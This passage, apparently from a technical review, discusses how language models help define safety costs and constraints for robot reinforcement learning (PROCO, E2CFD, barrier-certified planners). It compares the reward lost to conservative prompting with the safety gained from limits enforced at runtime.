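| FISOR alone | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Without the request to be conservative | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| Without the checks on the code | 1.45 | 0.15 |

PROCO made the policy safe on 15 of the 17 tasks, compared with none for FISOR alone. Both the wording and the checks helped, so the result is better evidence for a general safety instruction than DrEureka's comparison, which changed several parts of the prompt at once. But PROCO's prompt already named the hazard, and the general wording only widened the margin around it.

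With the conservative wording, reward fell by 72% and was close to zero in the four tasks that involved pressing buttons. A robot can avoid most hazards by hardly moving. The extra caution was sometimes unnecessary. In one speed-limit task, the policy had no violations with or without the conservative wording, but its reward dropped from 0.81 to 0.48 when the wording was added.

FISOR alone also had no information about what counted as unsafe, so the comparison mostly shows the value of stating the constraint, not that a language model writes better cost functions than an engineer. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that a person could write the function instead, and that the method fails if the observations don't contain the necessary variables.

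#### Earlier cost functions

Earlier work also began with stated requirements. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), a language model interprets a written constraint and predicts its cost, so nobody has to write a cost function by hand.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, had a language model write cost functions as code. Their system adds the result to the reward, so during training it works as an ordinary penalty. Their more useful idea for a search like Eureka's is a fitness function that takes safety into account:

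F(π) = J_R(π) if J_C(π) ≤ d, and −n otherwise

Here, d is the cost limit and n is a very large number. With a limit of five impacts a minute, the violent humanoid would lose to the gentle one no matter how fast it ran. But in the system, the language model also writes the fitness function, so the reward code and the fitness function can both omit the same harm.

### Enforcing limits while the robot runs

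Other recent systems enforce limits after training, while the robot operates. According to *From Words to Safety* (2025), most robotics methods that use language turn it into rewards, and only a handful derive explicit safety constraints. The paper's system turns written instructions into constraints for a mobile robot, and a safety filter enforces them as the robot moves.

In *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026) put a planner between a vision-language model and the robot's legs. The model interprets the command, and the planner chooses a path subject to a barrier function, a measure of how far the robot is from danger. Such a constraint typically lets the robot use up only a fraction of its remaining margin at each step, so it must slow down as it approaches an obstacle. The planner provably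 avoids collisions under stated assumptions, and the researchers tested it on real humanoids and four-legged robots.

Enforced limits can cover more than collisions. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) lists colliding joints, excessive torque and slipping feet among the faults of policies trained without constraints. Its controller enforces strict and flexible limits during training or operation, and a six-legged robot used it on snowy slopes and stairs.

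A limit enforced in the controller still applies if the language model omits a penalty, gives it the wrong sign or deletes it during revision. The reward search can't remove the limit as long as it is outside the code that the model can edit. But someone still has to decide which quantities to limit, since a planner that prevents collisions with walls won't keep a knee motor from overheating.

Language models might help fill in that list. *From Words to Safety* describes an earlier system in which a vision-language model infers from an image of the scene which constraints a robot arm should respect, and a filter enforces them. This could protect a vase that the user never mentioned, if the model recognizes it as fragile. It is less likely to help with torque or joint wear, which the image doesn't show.
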